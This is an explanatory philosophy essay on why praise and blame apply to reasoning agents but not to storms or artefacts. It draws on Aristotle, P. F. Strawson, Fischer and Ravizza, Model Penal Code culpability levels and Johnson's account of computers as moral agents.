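# Why praise and blame apply to reasoning agents and not to storms or artefacts, and Dennett's degrees of agency

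## What praise and blame are, and what they are aimed at

Praise and blame are responses to agents for what they do, and sometimes for what they are like. People praise and blame one another every day, but stones or the weather only in passing. Philosophers of moral responsibility ask what a being must be able to do before such responses make sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* (2004), Aristotle seems to have been the first to build an explicit theory of moral responsibility. He held that praise and blame suit only a being with the capacity for decision, and only for what it does voluntarily, meaning that the act starts in the agent and the agent knows what it is doing.

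In each of seven cases, a woman standing at the top of the stone steps outside her building falls and breaks her wrist. The cause is different each time, but the fracture, the pain and the six weeks in plaster are the same.

- A storm gust knocks her over.
- The building's automatic door, whose sensor has failed, swings into her.
- A neighbour's dog jumps up at her.
- A toddler runs into her knees with a toy cart.
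- A sleepwalker, fast asleep, comes out of the door and barges into her.
- A careless man carries a mattress out without looking where he is going.
- A malicious man pushes her, because he wants her hurt.

After the gust she may wish she had stayed indoors, but nobody thinks she should resent the wind. The door needs repair, and whoever installed it may have to answer for the fault. The dog needs a lead. Telling the toddler off might be appropriate, though mostly as a way of teaching. The sleepwalker will probably be mortified, and it would be harsh to hold the fall against him, though she could fairly ask him to lock his door at night. The man with the mattress owes her an apology. The man who pushed her owes her much more than an apology, and she has good reason to resent him and call the police.

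### Causes and culprits

Whatever caused the fall is causally responsible for it, whether that is a person or a storm. To be morally responsible for an outcome is to be open to praise or blame for it, which a storm cannot be. We also use "to blame" in a purely causal sense, as when we say that a hurricane is to blame for wrecking a harbour, or the cat for knocking over a vase. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) notes that philosophers nearly always set this use aside and study the blame that a person gives up in forgiving someone. The woman has nothing to forgive the wind for, but she can forgive the man with the mattress while still thinking that he caused her fall.

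People, too, can cause things without being morally responsible for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry, *Moral Responsibility*, describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. That person caused the explosion but may not deserve blame for it. A young child can cause an outcome without meeting even the general requirements for moral responsibility. The word "responsibility" can also mean a duty, as when it is a judge's responsibility to instruct the jury, but having a duty does not by itself earn anyone praise or blame.

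Eugene Chislenko, in *Causal Blame*, thinks that philosophers have separated the two kinds of blame too quickly. In his example, a forensic expert blames the brakes for a car crash. Her supervisor, who has noticed how late the driver braked, blames the driver, and an office worker nearby adds, more angrily, "So do I." The supervisor may only be naming a cause. The office worker may be condemning the driver, or she may just be cross with the expert, and she might not be able to say which. Chislenko argues that part of blaming a person is focusing on that person as a cause. This would explain why blamers tend to exaggerate one person's part in an event, and why blame weakens once they think about that person's history. He seems right that a remark can be hard to classify, but it does not follow that the brakes can be blamed in the same way as the driver. Chislenko does not claim that they can,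 and he sees no need to imagine anything interpersonal in the expert's blame of the brakes.

Regret is possible even when a gust caused the fall. To regret the fall is to wish that it had not happened, and both the sleepwalker and the woman can wish this without thinking that anyone did wrong. Blame, however, requires that somebody fell short. The philosopher George Sher has proposed that blame is roughly regret plus a judgement of wrongdoing: to blame someone is to believe that they acted badly and to desire, out of a general commitment to morality, that they had not. Angela Smith replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on blame, that a criminal's mother may believe that her son did wrong, wish deeply that he hadn't, and still not blame him.

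Similarly, harm and wrong can occur separately. A harm is a setback to someone's interests, and a wrong is a failure to treat someone as one ought. The gust harms the woman without wronging her. The malicious man would have wronged her even if she had caught the handrail and kept her footing. In some cases there is hardly any harm apart from the wrong. The British philosopher P. F. Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, observed that the injury in deliberate rudeness or indifference lies mainly or entirely in the attitude shown.

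### What people do when they blame

Suppose that the woman blames the man who pushed her. On one account, she is making a judgement about him. J. J. C. Smart compared praise and its opposite, which he called dispraise, to grading apples in a shop. A professor can dispraise a young philosopher's clumsy writing in a reference letter without blaming him for it, because blame also implies that the person is responsible. Artefacts can be graded too, so calling a knife good praises it in Smart's sense without implying that it is responsible for anything. Other philosophers hold that to blame someone is to judge, more specifically, that they have shown ill will. But blame seems to require more than a judgement, since a criminal's accomplice may agree that the crime was wrong and still admire how well his partner carried it out. Gary Watson complained that accounts like these turn us into "moral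 clerks" who record faults from a distance.

Followers of Strawson treat feeling as central to praise and blame. Strawson used the term "reactive attitudes" for resentment, gratitude, indignation, guilt and similar responses to the good or ill will people show one another, and R. Jay Wallace has argued that genuine blame requires some such emotion. Sher objects that we blame Nero for the burning of Rome without feeling anything. Wallace can answer that we then only judge Nero blameworthy, without blaming him. Chislenko suspects instead that our blame of long-dead wrongdoers is often just causal, the kind we give to hurricanes and faulty brakes.

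T. M. Scanlon treats blame as something between a judgement and a punishment. To blame a person, in his view, is to judge that they have done something that impairs one's relations with them, and to revise one's attitudes and intentions accordingly. The woman might, for example, stop trusting the man and stop greeting him on the stairs. Critics reply that people blame car thieves they have never met, and Wallace objects that Scanlon "leaves the blame out of blame". Others identify blame by its function, which they take to be protest or the communication of a demand. This helps explain why an apology so often settles things, but it has more trouble accounting for the many people who blame in silence.

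A gust of wind is not a fitting target of blame on any of these accounts, because it has no ill will to judge or resent, no relationship it could damage, and no ability to understand a protest. So we can conclude that blame doesn't apply to the weather without first settling what blame is.

The choice of account matters for the dog and the toddler, most clearly if blame is seen as a tool for changing behaviour. Moritz Schlick wrote in 1930 that to ask who is responsible is to ask whom we should punish or reward for punishment and reward to be effective. On this view, the past is irrelevant. Dogs then appear to be proper targets of blame, since rewards and scoldings shape what they do. Most people would say that the dog needs training but does not *deserve* anything, but Schlick wanted to drop the idea of desert. An older worry is that such views might sometimes imply that we should blame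 a person known to be innocent, if enough good came of it. Philosophers who hold that praise and blame must be deserved avoid both results, but they must then explain what it takes to deserve them.

Philosophers have written much less about praise than about blame. One likely reason is that people often think blameworthiness, unlike praiseworthiness, makes someone liable to sanctions, so getting the conditions for blame right seems more urgent. The standards also differ, since a minor wrong can earn blame while minimally decent behaviour does not seem enough for praise. A passer-by who pulls a child from a burning car deserves praise, but someone who merely refrains from pushing people down steps does not.

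### What intention adds

Strawson gives the example of someone treading on his hand. It may hurt just as much if the person did it by accident while trying to help as if they did it out of contempt or a wish to injure him, but only in the second case will he feel a certain kind and degree of resentment. He says the same of benefits. If someone helps him out of goodwill, he will reasonably feel grateful, but he will not feel that gratitude if the benefit was a side effect of a plan with some other aim. A farmer can be glad that the rain made his crops grow, but gratitude to the rain would be out of place.

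On Strawson's account, people respond to the will behind an act. Pleas such as "He didn't mean to" and "He's only a child" both concern that will, but the first excuses a responsible agent for one act, while the second exempts the child from being treated as a responsible agent at all.

Criminal law has had to define a wrongdoer's state of mind more exactly. Its term for the mental side of an offence is *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". The legal scholar Susan Pilcher, quoted in *Default Culpability Requirements* (2020), explains that the phrase meant that the person had consciously made a choice for which they could justly be blamed, not necessarily that they knew they were doing wrong. American statutes long expressed the idea in words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which, as Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* points out, have no fixed meaning. The *Model Penal Code*,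 which the American Law Institute drafted as a pattern for state legislatures, replaced them with four levels of culpability. The mattress and the push can illustrate all four.

| Level | State of mind about the result | On the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing it is the person's conscious aim | He pushes her because he wants her hurt |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that it is practically certain | He can see that the mattress will knock her down, and keeps going because he is in a hurry |
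| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | He thinks that someone may be on the steps, and walks out blind anyway |
| Negligence | The person is unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it | It never crosses his mind that anyone might be there |

The levels run from most to least culpable. The lower two require conduct that departs grossly from what a law-abiding or reasonable person would do in that situation, so a mere slip is not enough. A higher level also satisfies any requirement for a lower one, so the man who pushes her cannot escape a charge of negligence by proving that he did it on purpose. England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts twenty-five states whose culpability provisions show the Code's influence. One of them is New Hampshire, whose statute *General Requirements of Culpability* (New Hampshire General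 Court) requires one of the four levels for guilt of any murder, felony or misdemeanor.

Unlike the others, negligence fits Pilcher's description of the guilty mind rather badly, because the negligent man never noticed the risk and so made no conscious choice about it. If he deserves blame anyway, it must be because he could and should have noticed, which means that blame for negligence requires the ability to notice risks.

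Under the *Model Penal Code*, the question of a sleepwalker's level of culpability does not arise, because a bodily movement during sleep is not a voluntary act, and neither is a reflex or a convulsion. Guilt requires a voluntary act or the omission of an act that the person was physically able to perform. The Code makes exceptions for minor offences that it calls violations, and for offences elsewhere in the law where the legislature plainly meant to impose absolute liability. In these cases a person may be liable without having any of the four culpable states of mind. Someone who deserves no blame can therefore be legally liable, so a fine does not by itself show that the person fined did wrong.

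### Agents, patients and two kinds of standing

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can hold responsible for what it does. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally, whether or not anyone can hold it responsible. Some writers on animal ethics use "patient" only for beings that are not also agents, but on the broader definition used here, an ordinary adult is both. The woman on the steps is a patient in all seven versions, so her fall matters whoever or whatever caused it.

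The careless man and the malicious man are moral agents. So is the sleepwalker, though he is not exercising his agency as he comes through the door. The dog is a moral patient, and most philosophers would deny that it is an agent, although a minority ascribe some moral agency to animals because of their empathy and social rules. The toddler is a moral patient who will probably become an agent, though it is hard to say when. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on blame treats earthquakes and mosquitoes as easy cases and children and psychopaths as harder ones, because children and psychopaths can act in ways we would naturally call cruel without understanding or appreciating moral norms.

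"Moral standing" can mean either status, and this causes confusion. When Angela Smith writes that a person who reproaches herself for her attitude to me recognises my moral standing, she means my claim to better treatment, which is standing as a patient. When Michael Zimmerman writes that blame marks someone's moral standing as "diminished", he has in mind a record of the person's own conduct, and only an agent has one of those. An infant has full standing of the first sort and none of the second. It can be wronged and can do no wrong. (The "standing to blame", which a hypocrite is said to lack, is a separate matter again, and concerns who may do the blaming.)

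The storm and the door have neither kind, at least on the usual view, though courts in past centuries sometimes put objects as well as animals on trial. The door is an artefact, a thing that people make for a purpose, and the word covers everything from a knife to a computer program. Unlike a storm, an artefact always has people who made it and usually has people who use it.

The door also lacks phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience. A state is felt if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when you have a broken wrist. Felt experience is one common reason for counting a being as a patient, but it is less clear whether an agent needs it. The culpability levels depend on what a person aims at, knows or ought to notice. Machines now raise the question of whether a being could have aims and knowledge without feeling anything, which there has been little need to ask about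 human defendants.

### Where the disagreements lie

Many philosophers hold that blame fits only a being that can recognise reasons for and against acting and adjust its conduct to them. A common view of technology is that any morality in an artefact comes from the people who make and use it. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) tied responsible personhood to having beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires, and he placed simple organisms, animals, children, adults and machines on one scale of competence. Some writers on computing deny that a moral agent needs a mind, while their opponents require a mind and often a conscious one. Philosophers also disagree about whether responsibility grows by degrees or starts at a threshold. When a machine does harm that no human chose, some see a responsibility gap, meaning that blame seems called for but no one meets the conditions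 for it. Others answer that the machine's makers, owners or operators are responsible. People do sometimes blame machines, which may be a mistake or may be a response to something real about the machines. Some think present AI systems already act for reasons in a modest sense, and others think they only produce behaviour that looks like it.

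## The view that only beings able to respond to reasons can be blamed

Aristotle gives the oldest developed version of this view in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He writes that we praise and blame people for voluntary acts, but pardon and sometimes pity them for involuntary ones. A voluntary act must start in the agent, and the agent must know the circumstances. A man whom the wind carries off fails the first condition, because he contributes nothing to where he ends up. Someone who gives a friend a drink to save his life, and kills him with it, meets the first condition because he moved his own hand, but fails the second because he did not know what he was doing.

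In Aristotle's view, only some kinds of ignorance excuse. A fencer who wounds someone because he didn't know the button had come off his spear deserves pardon if he is sorry. A man who doesn't know that it is wrong to stab people gets no pardon, because that sort of ignorance makes people wicked. Acts done under threat or in an emergency are harder to classify. A captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm would never do so in calm weather, but he prefers it at the time and the movement starts in him, so his act is closer to voluntary than involuntary.

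### Voluntary acts and chosen ones

A man who pushes a woman and a dog that jumps up at her can both be acting voluntarily, since Aristotle says that children and the lower animals act voluntarily too. But he says they lack choice, which he defines as deliberate desire for things in our own power. A person who chooses wants some end, works back through the means until he reaches something he can do now, and then wants to do that. The dog jumps because it sees the woman and wants to greet her, without deliberating about how.

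It is less clear whether Aristotle would let us blame the dog. His opening sentence attaches praise and blame to whatever is voluntary, which would include what the dog does. But he also thinks that choice reveals character better than actions do, and he refuses to call a wild beast brave when it charges because someone has wounded it. The beast foresees none of the danger, and if it were brave, a hungry donkey would be too, since blows will not drive it from its food. The beast's passion would be courage only "if choice and motive be added". So animals at least cannot earn the praise given to virtue. In *Choice and Moral Responsibility in Nicomachean Ethics iii 1-5*, Bobzien (2014) treats the overall aim of these chapters as an unresolved question and concentrates on what they say about responsibility for actions and character.

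Immanuel Kant wrote in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its *idea* of a law, and so on principle. The gust moves according to physical laws but has no idea of them, while the man with the mattress can think "I should look before I walk out of a door" and act on it. Aristotle says that we deliberate only about means, but Kant's agent can also ask whether anybody ought to pursue a given end. The malicious man may have worked out very carefully how to hurt his neighbour, but he could also have asked whether he should hurt her at all.

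### Excuses, exemptions and the objective attitude

Strawson approaches responsibility by looking at how people who deal with one another react, and at what makes them stop reacting that way. In his account, we constantly demand some degree of goodwill from others, or at least the absence of ill will. We feel resentment when someone flouts that demand towards us, indignation when they flout it towards somebody else, and guilt when we flout it ourselves. He doubts that anyone could have one of these reactions without the others. He calls a man who resented every slight to himself but never minded a slight to anyone else a "moral solipsist", and finds such a person barely imaginable.

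Someone who offers an excuse such as "He didn't know" or "They left him no alternative" accepts that the demand applies to the person and claims that he met it. If somebody shoved the man with the mattress from behind, the woman has no reason to resent him for her fall, but she could still resent him tomorrow for being rude.

An exemption lifts the demand itself. Some exemptions are temporary, as when we say "He wasn't himself" of a person who acted under great strain or post-hypnotic suggestion. Strawson thinks the more important exemptions are for people we see as deranged, compulsive or very young. With them we tend to move from a "participant" attitude to an "objective" one, in which we see the other person as someone to manage, treat, train or avoid. The objective attitude can include fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. Someone whose attitude to a person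 is wholly objective can still fight or talk to him, but cannot quarrel or reason with him.

We can also take the objective attitude towards normal adults. We may look at a colleague this way for the sake of policy, out of curiosity, or because dealing with him has become exhausting, though Strawson thinks we can't keep it up for long. Parents of young children can hold neither the objective nor the participant attitude in a pure form, and they move gradually from the first towards the second. We make no such shift with the weather, because we never demanded anything of it.

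Strawson only hints at what a being must be able to do to be a proper object of the participant attitude. He suggests that it must live in the real world, have conscious purposes that make sense of its behaviour, be open to reasoning, and have some moral sense. Russell, in *Free Will and Moral Sentiments*, thinks this says too little and complains that Strawson confuses being abnormal with lacking a capacity. The complaint is fair, because everyone could lack some ability that blame turns out to require, even though not everyone can be abnormal. As Russell explains, R. Jay Wallace filled the gap by requiring the power to grasp and apply moral reasons and the power to control one's behaviour in the light of them. Wallace's test is fairness, since it would be unfair to hold someone to a demand if they could not see the reasons for it or could not act on them.

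### Blame as a demand that needs a hearer

Gary Watson argued for the same requirement in a different way, and Stephen Darwall and David Shoemaker have since taken the same approach. They hold that blame is a way of addressing someone. Macnamara's *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency* sets out and defends this argument. If we treat the address as a demand, as Watson and Darwall do, the argument runs roughly as follows.

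1. A morally responsible agent is a suitable target of blame.
2. To blame someone, by feeling resentment or indignation, is to address a demand to that person in particular.
3. A being is a suitable target of a demand only if it has the abilities it would need to grasp the demand and meet it.
4. To meet this demand is to acknowledge one's fault sincerely, typically by feeling guilty and making amends.
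5. Only a being that can appreciate moral reasons can do that.
6. So only a being that can appreciate moral reasons is a morally responsible agent.

A storm fails at the third step because it can't understand a demand. The second step depends on the demand being addressed to someone in particular. Macnamara compares blame to telling her children to clean their rooms. If their grandmother overhears and cleans the rooms instead, her demand to the children has not been met. Similarly, the woman on the steps would not be satisfied if a passer-by apologised for the push.

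T. M. Scanlon objects that only the expression of blame is communication, and that people can blame someone without saying so. Macnamara replies by distinguishing a message from the act of sending it. A "No Trespassing" sign is already a message while it is still in the owner's garage. She argues that resentment is like the sign because it represents someone as having done wrong and has the function of getting that person to see it too. By "function" she means roughly what biologists mean when they say that hearts are for pumping blood, which is that hearts exist now partly because past hearts pumped blood. Past resentment produced guilt, guilt led to apologies, and apologies held together the communities in which people learn to care about morality and so to feel resentment.

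The evidence for this history is rather indirect. Psychologists have found that both angry and fearful faces elicit fear in those who see them, but Macnamara acknowledges that no specific research shows that resentful faces elicit guilt. She relies partly on everyday experience, in which people quite often respond to resentment with more resentment.

Matthew Talbert objects instead that someone who protests against an injustice may have no hope of converting the wrongdoer and may only want to affirm her own standing as a moral patient. Angela Smith similarly argues that people who blame American slaveholders long after their deaths are seeking acknowledgement from the rest of us. Macnamara answers that a thing keeps its function when it is put to other uses, as a stapler that props open a door is still for fastening papers. This seems right about staplers, but a critic of the third step can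 accept that blame has this function and still ask why a person on whom it cannot work must therefore be innocent. Dead slaveholders cannot feel guilty either, so the argument should be about the abilities they had while they were alive.

Watson himself noticed that if blame fits only members of the moral community, a person so evil that moral appeals no longer reach him seems to be exempt. Robert H. Wallace (not R. Jay Wallace) counts this as one of two "damning problems" for Strawson's theory. The natural reply is to distinguish people who cannot take in a moral demand from those who won't. Someone who understands what others ask of him and refuses has the ability that the third step requires. The two can be very hard to tell apart, which is one reason philosophers argue so much about psychopaths.

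The argument also leaves out praise. Gratitude does not demand anything of the person who helped, so an argument about demands can't explain why it would be odd to thank the rain. Russell similarly criticises R. Jay Wallace for tying responsibility to broken obligations and so leaving no room for praise and approval.

### Guidance control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the most detailed account of the required ability in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They begin by denying that a responsible agent must have been able to do otherwise. In one example, a learner driver in a car with dual controls turns right, as her instructor wants. If she had tried to turn left, he would have taken over and made the car go right. She lacked what they call regulative control, because she couldn't have made the car go anywhere else, but she had guidance control, because she did guide it to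 the right. They think responsibility requires only guidance control.

Harry Frankfurt introduced a type of example in 1969 that extends the point to choices. Suppose a neurosurgeon has secretly put a device in the malicious man's brain that would have forced him to push the woman if he had wavered. He doesn't waver, the device does nothing, and he pushes her out of spite. He could not have avoided pushing her, yet he seems as much to blame as he was without the device. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that we should look at the mechanism that actually produced the act, meaning the process that led to it, such as ordinary practical reasoning or habit. We then hold that mechanism fixed, imagine the person had different reasons, and ask what would have happened.

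The mechanism has to be *receptive* to reasons, meaning it can recognise them. This requirement is fairly strict, because the person must recognise reasons in a pattern that others can understand, and some of those reasons must be moral. A man who would see a £10 fine as a reason not to push people, but wouldn't see a £20 fine as one, doesn't have a sane grasp of reasons, even though he gets one case right.

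The mechanism must also be *reactive*, meaning that it can turn a recognised reason into action. This requirement is much weaker. It is met if there is one possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, the person has sufficient reason to do otherwise, and he does otherwise for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza keep the requirement weak because people often see what they should do and then don't do it. If responsibility required us to act reliably on the reasons we see, weakness of will would be an excuse. They also hold that reactivity is "all of a piece", so that a mechanism which can react to one good reason can react to any.

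Alfred Mele's example of an agoraphobic makes that last claim hard to accept. The man has not left his house for ten years and misses his daughter's wedding next door. He would run outside if the house were on fire, so he counts as reactive, but it seems harsh to blame him for missing the wedding. A fire might give him strength he otherwise lacks. The account should probably require him to react in more than one extreme case, though it is difficult to say how many without excusing everyone who finds it hard to do the right thing.

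Finally, the mechanism must be the agent's *own*. If the neurosurgeon had secretly replaced the man's practical reasoning with a new system that responded well to reasons, its first decisions would not seem to be his. Fischer and Ravizza say that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, usually while growing up. They come to believe that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them. Both beliefs must be based on evidence in an appropriate way. An odd result is that someone who sincerely rejected all blame, perhaps on philosophical grounds, might lack the second belief and so not be responsible.

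In the example of the steps, the gust has no mechanism that could recognise a reason. The automatic door has a sensor, but even a working sensor would treat a woman and a large parcel alike. The dog comes closer to responding to reasons, since the offer of a biscuit might have kept it on the ground. But it could not treat the danger to the woman as a reason, and it has never come to see itself as a fair target of blame. Much the same is true of the toddler, except that he is learning.

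The sleepwalker may have steered around the furniture on his way out, but while asleep he could not treat the woman's safety as a reason. If he knew that he sleepwalked and left the door unlocked, Fischer and Ravizza would trace his responsibility to that earlier decision, made while awake, as they would with a drunk driver who chose to drink. The man with the mattress acted from ordinary habit, but a shout of "Someone's on the steps!" would have stopped him, so he had guidance control when he walked out. The malicious man meets every condition, since he knew that the push would hurt her, which was a reason against it, and he would presumably not have pushed her if a police officer had been standing there.

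### Blame as a way of influencing people

On J. J. C. Smart's forward-looking account, blame is justified by its influence on future behaviour, and talk of desert is only a hindrance. In *Free-Will, Praise and Blame* (1961), Smart describes a boy called Tommy who hasn't done his homework. If Tommy is not clever enough, threats will not make him cleverer, so the schoolmaster says he is not to blame. If Tommy is lazy, threats and promises may get him to work, so the schoolmaster blames him. The schoolmaster can blame Tommy even if he believes that Tommy inherited his laziness.

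Smart can easily explain why we don't blame the wind. He has more trouble with the dog, as Schlick did, because scolding may well influence it. He could accept that the dog and the man differ only in degree, or he could point to how the influence works. The dog has to be scolded itself, probably many times, and soon after it jumps. The man can learn from hearing a neighbour tell somebody else off, and he can apply the reason to cases the neighbour never mentioned, such as carrying a ladder. This second answer separates the man from the dog, but only by appealing to the ability to take in reasons. The forward-looking account would then explain what blame is for, but its view of who can be blamed would come from the philosophers it was supposed to replace.

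Strawson objected that to defend blame only by its usefulness is to describe a world in which everyone takes the objective attitude to offenders and thinks in terms of policy, treatment and control. He asked who except the powerful could act on such a recommendation. He did not deny that blame is useful, and he thought that any society has some belief in the utility of its punishments. McGeer (2014) even attributes an "avowedly consequentialist" position to him. His objection can be consistent with the usefulness of blame if good effects explain why people have the practice, while each act of blame responds to what somebody has already done. This would also avoid the old worry about innocent scapegoats, provided that blamers respond to the past and are not also guided by the effects.

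### Carelessness and unreflective goodness

People seldom deliberate before being careless. In George Sher's example, a woman leaves the family dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. This normally takes a few minutes, but a dispute about the children's behaviour keeps her there for hours. She forgets the dog and later finds it unconscious. She never decided to neglect it, but many people would still blame her, and they would certainly blame the man with the mattress.

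Aristotle's reply to this kind of case is that we punish people for ignorance that comes from carelessness because they had the power to take care. He notes that some laws doubled the penalty for drunken offenders, who could have avoided getting drunk. He also considers the objection that a man may just be the kind who doesn't take care, and answers that the man became so by living slackly. The man may be unable to change now, just as he cannot call back a stone he has thrown, but becoming careless was up to him, as throwing the stone was.

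That answer works for the drunk, but the mother in Sher's example may have no history of carelessness. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a better answer for her case. He argued that we may hold people responsible for failing to use a capacity they have, so long as they had a fair opportunity to use it. She was able to remember the dog, and nothing prevented her. Some philosophers still find it unfair to blame a person for a thought that didn't occur to her, and think that negligence deserves blame only if it results from some earlier, knowing fault. Both sides assume that the agent had the relevant abilities, and they disagree about how she must have used them to deserve blame.

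Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), uses Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn to make a similar point about praise. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a runaway slave is stealing, and his conscience tells him to turn Jim in. He sets off to do so, but when he meets two men looking for runaways, he finds that he can't, and he lets them think there is smallpox on the raft. Afterwards he feels bad and concludes that he is too weak to do right.

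If praise required good deliberation, Huck would deserve none, because he deliberated and concluded that he should betray his friend Jim. Kant would not have given him full credit either. He thought that helping others merely out of sympathy deserves praise and encouragement but has no true moral worth. Arpaly argues that Huck deserves more credit than this. Over weeks on the river, he has talked with Jim, watched him hope and worry, and come to see him as a person much like himself. That is a moral reason not to betray Jim, and Huck responds to it without recognising it as one or being able to state it.

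One could reply that Huck is merely soft-hearted and did well by luck, as a friendly dog does when it keeps a lonely person company. Whether this is right depends on what would have changed his behaviour. If Huck would have protected anybody with a sad face, he was merely soft-hearted. But he was responding to the right thing if it mattered to him that Jim was a person who trusted him. Arpaly does not give dogs the same credit, because they cannot grasp or even track considerations such as respect for persons.

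Deliberation therefore seems unnecessary, and Aristotle's definition of choice is too strict if we read it as a condition on each praiseworthy act. Aristotle may have seen this. He says that a man who stays calm in a sudden alarm is braver than one who had time to prepare, because the quick reaction comes more from his character. Fischer and Ravizza's account covers such cases, since a habit or an unreflective sympathy can also be receptive to reasons.

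### Capacities that nobody chose

The malicious man could recognise reasons and act on them, but he did not choose to be so strongly moved by spite. Aristotle considers the objection that everyone pursues what looks good to them and nobody controls how things look to them. He answers that we are "somehow partly responsible" for our characters. He adds that if we were not, virtue would be no more voluntary than vice, but this does not show that either is voluntary.

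Galen Strawson, P. F. Strawson's son, turned the objection into a regress in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994). He argued that you do what you do because of the way you are, so to be ultimately responsible for what you do, you would have to be responsible for the way you are, at least in certain mental respects. You would have to have chosen to be that way, but you would have made that choice because of the way you already were. You would then have to be responsible for that earlier self too, and so on without end. The argument doesn't depend on determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, because if chance helped form you, you didn't choose that either.

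P. F. Strawson responded to worries of this kind about determinism. Paul Russell, in *Moral Sense and the Foundations of Responsibility* (2011), finds three arguments in his response. First, determinism does not imply that everybody acts by accident or is abnormal, so it supplies no universal excuse or exemption. Second, we would in any case be psychologically unable to give up the reactive attitudes altogether. Third, if we could choose, it would be sensible to decide by what human life stood to gain or lose. Pamela Hieronymi, in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, describes another common reading, on which nobody can question a whole practice using notions that the practice itself supplies. She thinks that neither this reading nor the psychological one prepares us for Strawson's central passage.

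The psychological argument is the easiest to resist. Russell points out that we might be unable to stop being prone to resentment and still find that no particular instance of it was justified. If we discovered that somebody had been secretly controlling everyone, we might go on feeling resentful, but that would not make the people around us deserve it.

Derk Pereboom's best-known argument, in *Living Without Free Will* (2001), compares four cases in which a man called Plum kills White for selfish reasons. In each case, Plum can grasp moral reasons and sometimes acts on them. In the first, neuroscientists secretly produce his reasoning moment by moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life and then left him alone. In the third, his family and community trained him to be selfish when he was too young to resist. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where determinism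 is true. Most people would say that Plum does not deserve blame in the first case. Pereboom finds no difference between any case and the next that would make Plum deserve blame, so he concludes that Plum does not deserve it in the fourth case either.

Fischer and Ravizza can say that in the first version the mechanism isn't Plum's own. It is harder for them to say this about the third, since all children receive some training that they are too young to resist. Michael McKenna runs the argument backwards. The ordinary Plum seems responsible, no step between the cases makes a difference, and so perhaps the manipulated Plum is responsible too. It is hard to see how to settle this except by asking whether we are surer that the ordinary Plum is responsible or that the manipulated Plum is not.

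Our reactions to real people help little here, because they conflict. Watson discusses Robert Harris, who murdered two teenage boys in California in 1978 and joked about it afterwards. His crimes horrify most readers. When they learn how brutally his parents treated him as a child, many also begin to pity him, though they are still horrified. Some wonder what they would have become in his place.

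Galen Strawson explains ultimate responsibility as the kind that could make sense of eternal punishment in hell, and a critic of the sceptics can ask why ordinary blame should require it. Dennett argues that people can grow into responsibility without having made themselves from nothing. This has some force against the regress, since we usually praise or criticise how people use their abilities without asking whether they built those abilities themselves. It has less force against Pereboom, who is concerned only with whether anybody deserves to suffer blame just for having knowingly done wrong.

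Pereboom keeps more of ordinary life than P. F. Strawson thought a sceptic could. He would give up resentment and retributive punishment, and he compares detaining dangerous offenders to quarantine, which we can justify without thinking that the sick deserve it. Russell notes that Pereboom and other critics deny that this would leave us in the bleak isolation of a permanently objective attitude, since love and friendship may not depend on resentment. Pereboom also keeps a forward-looking form of blame that appeals to the wrongdoer's grasp of reasons. He would still ask the man on the steps why he pushed her, and ask him to become someone who wouldn't do it again.

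## The view that artefacts carry only the morality of their makers and users

When we call an artefact good, we usually mean that it serves its purpose well, which leaves open whether the purpose is good. We judge a knife by whether it cuts well, keeps its edge and stays steady in the hand, because people need knives for cutting. It is no worse a knife when a murderer uses it than when a cook does. Similarly, a thumbscrew that causes terrible pain with little effort is a good thumbscrew, though it would be better if nobody had ever made one.

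Peter Geach argued in *Good and Evil* (1956) that the meaning of "good", like that of "big", depends on the noun it goes with. A flea is an animal, but a big flea is not a big animal. He thought this also holds for "good person". Philippa Foot argued in *Natural Goodness* (2001) that we judge people by what human life requires, much as we judge an oak's roots by what oaks require. If they are right, we judge both knives and people by standards that depend on the kind of thing they are. But Foot also held that moral judgements in particular concern a rational will, and a knife has no will.

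Aristotle noticed that deliberate mistakes reflect differently on skill and on virtue. A teacher who misspells a word on purpose is a better speller than one who does it by accident, but a man who hurts people on purpose is worse than one who hurts them by accident. A knife does nothing on purpose. If it goes blunt, the cook may be at fault for not sharpening it, and if it cuts well for years, the credit belongs to the cook or the smith.

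### Johnson on designer, artefact and user

The American philosopher Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), gives a similar account of computers. She begins with five conditions that she finds in the standard philosophical account of action. Behaviour counts as an action, and so is open to moral judgement, only if:

1. the agent has mental states that amount to a reason for acting, including beliefs, desires and an intending to act;
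2. the agent does something outwardly, such as moving an arm;
3. the mental states cause the movement;
4. the movement has an effect in the world; and
5. the effect falls on a moral patient, whom it can help or harm.

A computer can meet the last four conditions, for example when changes inside it send a signal that turns off someone's life support. Johnson thinks it fails the first, even if we agree to call its internal states mental, because it does not intend to act. She imagines two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. Both want to stop her from doing something terrible, and both see a gun. John shoots her and Jack does not. Johnson attributes the difference to human freedom, which she admits is somewhat mysterious. Some computers may also behave in ways that nothing fully determines, but she says we have no way of knowing whether they are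 free in the way people are.

This is the weakest part of her argument. Fischer and Ravizza would deny that responsibility requires this kind of freedom. And if we cannot know whether a computer's freedom is like ours, we should not be certain that it isn't. Her conclusion holds for knives and automatic doors, which cannot recognise reasons at all, but it is less certain for a machine that might one day have beliefs and intentions. Some writers, such as Floridi and Sanders, also deny that a moral agent needs mental states.

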